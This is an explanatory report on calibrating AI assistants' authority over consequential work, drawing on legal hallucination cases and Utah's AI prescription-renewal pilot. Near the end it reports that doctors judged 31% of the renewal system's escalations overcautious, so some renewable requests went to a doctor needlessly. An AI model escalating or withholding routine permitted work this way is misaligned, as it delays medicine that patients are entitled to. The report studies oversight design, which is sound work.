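# How much authority to give AI assistants over consequential work in healthcare, finance, law and defence

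## What is handed over, and what well-calibrated trust means

AI assistants are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that read documents, answer questions and carry out tasks. Hospitals, banks, law practices and armed forces use them on work that once needed a qualified person from start to finish. Some only answer questions, and a person decides whether to act on the answer. Others, called agents, carry out several steps and act through other software, for instance by sending an order to a pharmacy or moving a payment. Adoption has been quick in places. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules on legal AI in New York, cites one survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026.

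An output is consequential if it would change someone's treatment, money, legal position or physical safety once it took effect. The operator (the hospital, bank, law practice or military unit that deploys the system) decides what the system may do with such outputs. People disagree about how much the operator should permit and what remains for the person whose name goes on the result.

### From a draft to an audited decision

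Suppose a patient has run out of refills on a blood-pressure tablet she has taken for three years, and she asks her clinic for another ninety days' supply. Somebody has to compare the drug and dose with her record, look at her recent blood tests and her other medicines, decide whether to renew the prescription, and send the order to the pharmacy.

At the lowest degree of delegation, an AI system drafts. It fills in the form, and the doctor checks and decides. One step up, the system recommends. It reviews the record and proposes renewing the prescription, renewing it at a lower dose or seeing the patient first, and the doctor weighs the proposal and writes the order. Under prior approval, the system prepares the whole order, which goes to the pharmacy only after the doctor clicks to approve it. Under live supervision, orders go out automatically while a clinician watches the queue and can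 stop any of them. With later audit only, orders go out and a clinician reviews all of them, or a sample, the following week.

The prescription may be identical in all five cases, but they differ in what happens when the doctor does nothing. Under prior approval, the patient gets no tablets and will probably ring the clinic. Under live supervision, the tablets go out even if the prescription is wrong. A later audit can correct the next order and prompt a phone call, but by then the patient may have been taking the wrong dose for a week. A doctor decides under both recommending and prior approval, so the step between them looks smaller, but it reduces the doctor's part from writing an order to clicking to approve one.

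Operators can combine degrees of authority through escalation, which means handing a case to a person when a rule or an uncertainty threshold requires it. A clinic can then audit routine renewals afterwards but still require prior approval for any patient whose kidney tests have changed.

Graded scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a firm's own agents by risk, traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the role left to the user: operator (here the person at the controls, not the deploying firm), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These roles fit the renewal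 example only loosely. The approver signs off only on actions that someone has marked as consequential, or helps when the agent is stuck, which is closer to escalation than to approving every order. The observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues make two arguments that matter a good deal for regulated work. The first is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow job. The second is that autonomy, the extent to which an agent works without its user, is distinct from agency, which depends on the tools it can use. A renewal system that can only repeat an existing prescription has little agency, even if no doctor ever reviews its work. The clinic hands over much more authority if it lets the system change doses, even if the degree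 of review stays the same. Feng and colleagues leave open the hard question of how an agent at the approver level can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need a signature. They also worry that disengaged users will approve actions without looking.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for describing that worry come from research on autopilots and control rooms. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later work still relies on, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the system's output.

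Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A doctor who distrusts the renewal system may still approve sixty of its orders in a morning because checking them all would keep her at work until nine, while a colleague who trusts it may redo every check. Attitude can be a poor guide even to vigilance. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, because they found it socially harder to ask a person. Interviews with students can't establish how hospital staff behave, but these show that people can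 rely more on a source they trust less, which should concern operators.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how well the system performs the task at hand. Trust that exceeds performance is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, the standard terms that Parasuraman and Riley supplied in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the system poorly and make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill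 workers rejected automated controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If 29 out of 30 drug-interaction warnings on a prescription renewal screen are false, the doctor learns to click past the real one too. They use the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. An example would be a review queue added to a finished product in the week before launch.

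### Why a system has no single level of trustworthiness

A system's authority should be set separately for each of its functions, because it may be reliable at some and not at others. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows a system's separate functions rather than the system as a whole. They add that trust should also change when circumstances change what the system can do.

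Trust that matches a system's average accuracy can still be badly calibrated for particular cases. In an invented example, a clinic's system handles 1,000 renewals. In 900 of them nothing about the patient has changed, and the system gets 1% wrong, which makes nine errors. In the other 100 the notes record a recent hospital stay or a new diagnosis, and the system gets 20% wrong, which makes twenty errors. Overall it is right 97.1% of the time. A doctor who trusts it at 97% on every renewal trusts it slightly too little on the routine cases and far too much on the hundred patients most likely to come to harm.

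Williams describes the same trap in law. A lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents now has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones, but her good experience was with a different task. Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's national ethics guidance from 2024, accordingly makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the specific task. Well-calibrated trust can also become outdated, because vendors update models and performance can shift within a named version. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy, and a new tool or operating environment can invalidate a certificate. On this reasoning, authority should be granted for a specific task in a specific setting. A clinic may have good grounds to let a system renew unchanged prescriptions, with an audit later, but none to let it adjust a dose.

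### Two rates, and why the acceptance rate hides them

Trust is a state of mind, and an operator needs something it can measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, adopts an existing definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Williams turns this into two measurements for a given tool and task. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and stops, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects.

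Neither can be calculated from the share of outputs that reviewers accept, which is the figure most software reports. Suppose two doctors each review 100 renewals, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 89 | 81 |
| Correct outputs changed or rejected | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs stopped | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 1 | 9 |
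| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 10% |

These two doctors look the same on a dashboard because their acceptance rates are equal. The acceptance rate here is 0.9 × (1 − *f*) + 0.1 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. A 90% acceptance rate is therefore compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%, provided that the false override rate offsets it. Williams similarly notes that a high rate of acceptance at first review may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

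Reviewer B may also be worse than no reviewer. B stops one of the ten wrong renewals that would otherwise take effect, but alters or refuses correct renewals for nine patients. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that user involvement can sometimes degrade the result.

The accuracy of the final decisions is no better as a substitute for the catch rate. If a system errs once in 100 outputs, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is 99% accurate but catches no errors. To measure the catch rate, an operator must know independently which outputs were wrong, and a log of clicks does not contain that. Omissions make this harder because, as Williams observes, nothing in a draft points to what it left out, and the only way to find the gap is to redo the work. A renewal that overlooks last month's kidney test looks exactly like one for a patient who had no test.

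### What studies of trust measure

Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions does not report these two rates. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two are distinct. Researchers have measured both, for example, by counting how often people go along with the AI.

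Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, including only those with at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance, so these should be among the more careful studies in the field. Thirteen measured how often people followed wrong advice, and eight measured how often they neglected correct advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right.

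Questionnaires also have limitations. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions each and compared their ratings with the AI's actual performance on those cases. Participants hardly distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Their calibration did not improve over the fifteen cases. Of the briefings tested, only a disclosure of the model's limits reliably affected calibration case by case. It included a demonstration that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the model's answer.

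So an operator can learn almost nothing about safety from a finding that some feature raised users' trust in the system or their agreement with it. Agreement rises when people stop overriding correct outputs, but also when they stop catching wrong ones. A useful study uses outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and reports how often people override the right ones and how often they catch the wrong ones. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty had participants decide before they saw the advice, which lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but a doctor with a renewal queue sees the system's answer first. Evidence on whether human reviewers catch AI errors in practice therefore has to come mainly from trials with professionals doing their own work.

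Benk and Sokol also raise a deeper objection, that calibration presupposes somebody knows the correct answer. In many decisions nobody does, because the goals and the options are themselves unsettled. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Statistical decision theory offers one reply by making the idea of reliance precise, but they answer that it can do so only once the decision problem is settled. The objection seems right about a litigation strategy or the choice between two treatments. It has less force against the large part of regulated work that someone can check, such as whether the cited case exists, whether the dose matches the record, or whether the payment went to the right account. The two rates apply to that part, and an operator should not quote them for the rest.

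### What regulation adds

Badly calibrated trust can lead a user to accept a wrong film recommendation or a wrong renewal. Regulated work differs in having formal accountability for the error. The person who approves the work usually holds a licence that an authority can suspend. The approval discharges a duty to a particular patient, client or borrower, who can complain if that duty is breached. An outside authority, such as a medical board, a bank examiner or a court, can inspect the work and punish failures. Others can later use a record to reconstruct who did what. Defence fits this pattern imperfectly because it has a chain of command in place of the licence, and duties under the law of war to people who did not ask for the service.

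All four are at work in law. New York lawyers owe a duty of competence that extends to the technology they use. In 2026 the state's court system adopted a policy that includes a model rule judges can choose to use. Under that rule, a signature on an AI-assisted filing certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed it, and a signer who has not may be sanctioned. The courts keep the prompts of their own judges and staff as institutional records open to audit. Williams notes that these duties hardly mention trust, because law regulates conduct and not attitudes. He also notes that the signer takes personal responsibility for the filing, whatever the tool produced, but does not thereby assert that relying on the tool was appropriate. A reviewer who catches 10% of errors signs the same form as one who catches 90%, and is just as answerable.

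People hold four competing views on how much authority an operator may hand over under these conditions. The first, most developed in legal practice, is that a qualified person must check every output before it takes effect. The second is that autonomy should increase in steps as evidence builds up, as in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal. The third, associated with finance, is that controls should apply to the system itself, limiting what it can access and do. The fourth, argued most often about weapons and insurance denials, is that some decisions must stay with people however accurate the system becomes.

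## The view that a qualified person must check every output, as in legal practice

Clients rarely know enough law to check their lawyer's work, and a busy judge has to assume that the cases cited in a brief exist. The first view starts from this dependence on lawyers. A lawyer holds a licence, owes personal duties to the client and the court, and signs what she files, so everyone knows in advance who vouches for it. If she could answer a charge of misleading the court by saying that software wrote the passage, her duty would protect nobody, because a court can't suspend a program from practice or make it pay the other side's costs.

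People can hold this view and still think that AI tools are good at law. Senior lawyers have always signed work that trainees drafted, and they had to check it however talented the trainee was. Even a tool that invented only one citation in a thousand would leave some client with the invented one, and that client could fairly ask who had checked it. At least the plainest errors are easy to check for, since anyone can search the National Archives' database to see whether an English judgment exists. Failing to check largely harms other people. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, he listed the opponent's wasted money, the court's lost time and the genuine arguments that a client may lose.

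### What the rules ask of the signer

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure long predates generative AI and does not mention it. It requires at least one lawyer, or the party if she has no lawyer, to sign every pleading and motion. By presenting the paper to the court, the signer certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She also certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after that inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and the factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to get it. The court may sanction her for a breach, and her firm normally shares the responsibility. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give her 21 days to withdraw the paper, but a judge can raise the matter without waiting.

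Rule 11 leaves open what counts as a reasonable inquiry into a chatbot's answer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 partly answers this by tying the amount of checking to the tool and the task. As Williams explains, the opinion also requires lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, though they may draw on other people's expertise to do so. They may check less when earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A firm that had run a tool on a thousand leases, and knew how often it missed a break clause, could presumably review the next lease less closely.

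In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), England's High Court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it does to those who rely on a trainee's work. The judges were mainly concerned with free chatbots, but they made no exception for tools with a good record. A tax tribunal had suggested that litigants could reduce the risk of errors by, among other things, asking the tool not to answer when it was unsure, but the High Court did not accept that this made a material difference.

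The judgment also sets out what a court can do to a lawyer who fails to check. It can criticise the lawyer publicly, make a costs order, refer the lawyer to the professional regulator, or start contempt proceedings, which carry up to two years in prison. In the worst cases it can call in the police. The judges said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Carelessness doesn't amount to contempt, which requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The judges also extended responsibility to heads of chambers and managing partners. In future cases the court will ask whether they took practical measures to make their colleagues comply.

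Evidence about a tool can justify a lighter check under Opinion 512 but not under *Ayinde*, at least for citations.

### How an invented case reaches a judge

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. Legal citations follow a regular format, with two party names, a year, a court and a number, so a model can produce a perfectly formatted one whether or not the case exists. A lawyer asks the model for cases supporting a point and pastes the answer into her draft. A colleague reviews the draft for its argument and style, and sees no reason to question a correctly formatted citation. Someone then signs the document, and quite possibly nobody tries to look up the case until the other side does.

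That is roughly what happened in *Mata*. Neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find seven of the cases in a filing that ChatGPT had helped to produce, and the judge ordered the lawyer who filed it to supply them. According to the High Court's summary, he didn't try to locate them. His check was to ask ChatGPT, the source he was supposed to be checking, to summarise the cases it had cited, and he handed in the results. The judge called the legal analysis in them "gibberish", and the sanction was $5,000.

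In *Ayinde*, Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. The claim was that Haringey council had failed to house a man while it reviewed his application. One of the fake cases had the real reference number of a judgment about a charity's business rates. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, but later accepted that she might have picked up AI summaries from a search engine. The judges could not determine where the cases came from, but thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it.

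Forey's chambers and the charity that instructed her, Haringey Law Centre, should both have checked her draft before it reached the judge. Forey said that nobody at her chambers checked her written work in her second six months, but the chambers dispute her account of their supervision. The law centre employed a solicitor who shared responsibility for the claim, but it did not check barristers' citations because it relied on their expertise. It did not search for the cases even after the council's solicitor wrote that he couldn't find them. Instead, it asked Forey for copies, received none, and eventually sent the council a reply she had drafted, which treated the citations as cosmetic errors. The law centre's solicitor changed only "me" and "I" to "we". A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

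In the companion case, a solicitor relied on a client's legal research. The client, Hamad Al-Haroun, was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company, and had done the research partly with public AI tools. The solicitor put the results before the court without verifying them. A barrister who had also seen the papers advised against making the application but, by the solicitor's account, did not mention the citations. A judicial assistant then went through the list of 45 citations. Eighteen were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge deciding the application, and many of the others lacked the quoted words or did not support the point.

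These failures also happen outside small, overstretched practices. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, had written safeguards when its lawyers filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the Bankruptcy Code. According to the firm's letter to the judge, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, every lawyer had to complete two training modules before getting access to AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. Those records could not show whether anyone had read the cited cases. Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's older, general procedure for reviewing citations missed the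 AI errors along with others that appear to have been at least partly human. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors.

Other large firms have had similar trouble. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* notes that Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) by relying on AI search results, then reported itself to its regulator. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case in the High Court's survey, the judge pointed out two bogus citations in a brief. The lawyers, some of them at K&L Gates, removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it.

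In most of these cases, an opponent or the court found the errors, and the lawyers responsible had assumed that someone else had checked. A solicitor trusts a specialist barrister, a partner trusts a procedure, and each assumption is reasonable on its own. Attaching a full copy of every cited judgment would help, as the revenue authority did in a tax case the High Court describes. Lawyers would soon discover if a judgment didn't exist, and others would have something to inspect.

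### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the public list of AI hallucination cases that courts and journalists usually cite. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Williams gives an undated figure of over 2,293, so the safest estimate is a little over two thousand. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, and it has more than tripled since.

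Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. It leaves out mere allegations and does not try to track every fake citation. The list omits errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody noticed. Most advice letters and contracts never come before a judge. Missed authorities will also seldom appear, because it is much easier to discover that a cited case doesn't exist than that a better one was left out.

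The count has no denominator, so nobody can turn it into an error rate. AI use in court has also been rising quickly. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. With that increase, one would expect more invented citations even if lawyers had become no more careless.

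The list is also weaker evidence about professional review than its size suggests. Riana Pfefferkorn found, in an analysis for Stanford Law School quoted in Willison (2025), that people without a lawyer accounted for most of the American cases. Their filings show what happens when nobody qualified checks. Evidence on how often qualified reviewers catch errors comes mostly from trials in medicine.

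### How often legal research tools are wrong

Many specialist legal products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a database of real legal materials and gives the model what it finds to write from. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them. General-purpose models got 58% to 82% of case-law queries wrong in a 2024 study that Williams cites. Commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries when Magesh and colleagues tested them for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives those rates when it warns that retrieval does not stop hallucination.

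An unsupported answer may cite a real case that doesn't establish the point, so 17% and 33% are not rates of invented citations, and checking that each case exists would not reduce them to zero. Opinion 512 cited the study in 2024, so the products the study tested are more than two years out of date, and an operator shouldn't quote either figure for anything on sale now.

Newer figures for research tools are hard to find. The most recent test Williams discusses, *Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), evaluates software that detects bad citations in a finished brief. It also found that hallucination rates did not fall steadily from one generation of models to the next, which is relevant to the tools that write the citations. A vendor's assurance that it has moved to a newer model is therefore weak evidence that its product makes fewer errors.

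### Whether a lawyer can meet the duty

Williams's main argument, which is awkward for the first view, rests on the lack of current figures. To follow Opinion 512 and verify in proportion, a lawyer has to know how often her tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely she is to notice them. Nobody has collected that evidence for generative AI in legal work. In its own ethics guidance, the state bar association concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable. The lawyer therefore has no rational basis for checking less, and must either check everything or take a risk she can't estimate.

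Williams then describes what institutions offer in place of the evidence. New York's official documents tell legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates. They also recommend training and refer lawyers to specialists, though trainers have no settled findings to teach and the specialism barely exists. The court system approves AI tools for its staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. Williams's example of a written policy failing is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a federal case in Mississippi. The law firm required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material anyway. Williams criticises the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task needed.

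Litigation offers one counterexample, which he acknowledges. For more than a decade, courts have accepted software that sorts documents for disclosure by relevance, because the parties can measure how well it performs. The set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A drafted brief has none of these properties. It is a single piece of writing, often with no agreed right answer, and including one invented case is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of a set of emails.

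The argument is strong against proportionate checking but much weaker against the flat rule in *Ayinde*. A lawyer doesn't need an error rate to know that she should open a case before citing it, and if the material in *Withers* consisted of invented cases, better statistics about the tool would hardly have changed the need to check them. The missing evidence matters more for errors that a look-up won't reveal, such as a misread holding or an argument that overstates its authority. It matters most for omissions, which only repeating the research would reveal. Williams concludes that, for omissions, reviewing the output cannot discharge the duty even in principle.

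The rule therefore still stands without exceptions, but following it takes time. Suppose a brief with forty citations takes a lawyer ten hours to research and write by hand. With an AI system, she spends an hour getting a draft, then ten minutes on each citation, reading enough of the case to confirm that the draft describes it correctly. The total is seven hours and forty minutes, which saves her a little over two hours. If she also spends three hours searching for authorities that the system missed, the work takes forty minutes longer than it would have by hand. These numbers are invented, but the problem is known in the legal literature as the "verification-value paradox". On that account, the net value of using AI is often negligible once lawyers have verified the output by hand. heise online's *AI agents*, which draws on interviews in the Financial Times, applies the same test to business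 generally, counting AI as worthwhile if it still saves time after people have checked its work.

Defenders of checking reply that software can do the mechanical part and leave the judgement to the lawyer. Established products already check citations against legal databases. According to the UNC Law Library, Florida's new court rule requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Software can plainly check whether the authorities exist.

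The results from Liu and colleagues, as Williams reports them, support about half of this reply. The researchers planted errors in legal briefs and tested how well AI systems found them. The systems reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or real cases whose content the brief misrepresented. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

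If a brief has fifty citations and six are wrong, software with that catch rate will find five of the six and also flag at least six good ones. A lawyer who opens only the flagged cases saves time by reading about eleven instead of fifty, but she misses the last wrong citation. That citation is also likely to be the worst kind, a real case that doesn't say what the brief claims. Automated checking makes another *Mata* very hard to excuse, but for now lawyers still have to read the cases.

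### Garfield AI and the answerable solicitor

Another objection to requiring a qualified person is that many people can't afford one. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Unchecked AI may be the only help available to them. English regulators have tried keeping a solicitor answerable for the work without requiring one to do it.

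In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. According to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025), it acts only for claimants, charges £2 per letter, and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and responses to the other side's documents. The Law Gazette reported that authorisation took eight months.

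Under the conditions, Garfield may take a step only when the client has approved it. It may not propose case law, because the SRA regards that as a high-risk area for language models. It also does not advise on the merits of a claim, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. Named solicitors are responsible for every output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance. Professional discipline is separate from any compensation an injured client could recover.

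A year on, Garfield was doing much of a litigation solicitor's work. Slaughter and May describe its first reported win at trial, in 2026, for a freelance consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Garfield produced the letter before claim and the claim itself, answered a defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and prepared the trial bundle. A human barrister argued the case, which depended on the terms of an oral agreement. According to Garfield's own figures, clients have started more than 600 claims and it has recovered or resolved over £500,000. Neither these figures nor one win with a barrister in court shows how often its drafts are wrong or who catches the errors.

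Garfield is barred from proposing case law, which prevents the most common error in the cases where lawyers got into trouble. Sullivan & Cromwell had relied on people to follow a policy instead. The client can check much of what remains, since she knows what she invoiced and when, but she isn't qualified to judge whether a reply to a counterclaim concedes too much. In *Al-Haroun* the High Court held that a lawyer may not rely on a lay client for the accuracy of legal citations, and by the same reasoning a client's approval of a legal point should count for little. Checking legal points is therefore up to the solicitors, who are accountable for all of the outputs, although the SRA's conditions do not say that they must read each one before it goes out. The regulator asked for quality checks and monitoring, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase to catch problems early.

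## The view that autonomy should widen in steps, as in prescription renewal

When the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield, it asked for closer oversight during the launch phase, which implies that oversight could loosen once the firm had a record. Supporters of widening autonomy in steps make this a general rule. The operator starts the system on one narrow task, and a qualified person approves or refuses every output before it takes effect. These decisions form a record. If the record is good enough, the reviewer checks outputs after they take effect, and later checks only a sample. If it isn't, the system stays at the same step or is taken off the task.

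Prescription renewal shows why someone might object to reviewing every order for ever. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and can't get an appointment goes without them, and no board investigates because nobody did anything wrong. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months to see one. If software can renew the tablets as safely as a doctor, requiring a doctor to approve each order keeps some patients from their medicine without making anyone safer. But letting the software prescribe alone from the first day would risk harming the same patients, since nobody would yet know how safe it was. By reviewing every order at first, doctors can find out how safe the software is while they can still stop the wrong orders. Medicine trains new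 doctors in much the same way, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists a "digital residency" as a possible long-term model for regulating AI.

Supporters probably overstate how many lives are at stake. Utah and Doctronic, the company running the state's first pilot, both cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicine as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. His examples include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal doesn't fix.

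### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time to study the result. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic already offered a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors when it applied. The terms of its pilot are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, is the version the parties signed in October 2025. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

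Under the agreement, Doctronic's software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The attached list has 192 entries, including common drugs for cholesterol, depression, asthma and diabetes, but no injectables. The state has since removed two entries, butalbital (a sedative in some headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats).

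A patient first proves her identity through an outside company that meets a federal standard. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches hers and reads the drug and dose. It then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the software escalates the case to a Utah doctor. Otherwise it asks the patient why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether she has been ill or had the blood tests the drug requires. It approves the renewal if her answers fit clinical guidelines, and escalates the case if they conflict or suggest a complication.

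The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient's own doctor, who wrote the original prescription, has no part in the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this doctor gets no alert, although Doctronic sends the renewal to Surescripts, where the doctor's records system may pick it up. Pavelle says it is up to the patient to tell the doctor.

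Every month Doctronic must tell the state how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and what patients complained about. It must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases and report any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients paid $4 per renewal at launch, and Doctronic had malpractice insurance that held the system to the same standard as a physician. The state now says publicly that its agreements require malpractice cover or self-insurance. The agreement Doctronic signed has no such clause, so the requirement presumably came later.

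### From every order to a sample

The pilot has three phases. In phase 1, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews them afterwards. In phase 3, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic therefore moves from prior approval to later audit without a stage of live supervision. From phase 2 onwards, only the pharmacist can catch a wrong renewal before it reaches the patient.

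Press accounts conflict on when the phases change. In January, Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Under the signed agreement, phase 1 covered the first 250 patients, regardless of drug. The state later amended the agreement, which now closely resembles the Becker's report. Each group of drugs advances separately once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and the state still has to approve the move.

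The amendment is an improvement. Under the original rule, the cases of 250 patients who mostly took cholesterol and blood-pressure tablets could have moved blood thinners out of phase 1 too, even if hardly anyone had asked for one. The agreement's list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups the state means, doctors will have to review 2,250 prescriptions, 250 in each class, before the whole list leaves phase 1. The amendment doesn't address the statistical question of how much 250 error-free cases can show about a rare error.

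In phase 2, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Sampling begins only in phase 3, so Fierce Healthcare is wrong to describe phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases.

The agreement's main weakness is that it sets no pass mark for Doctronic to advance, although it lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. Later Utah agreements are stricter. Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, must show that doctors agree with more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's system diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams for it. In the first stage, two doctors must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must never have missed a "hard stop", such as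 a pregnant patient. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must return to full review immediately.

### The first five months

The state published its first substantial results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new lab tests. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed these and usually found the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of the recommendations. Doctors thought 69% of the escalations were justified and 31% were overcautious.

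At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would query about 65 of those, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. The system would escalate the other 280 requests, including 87 that it could have renewed.

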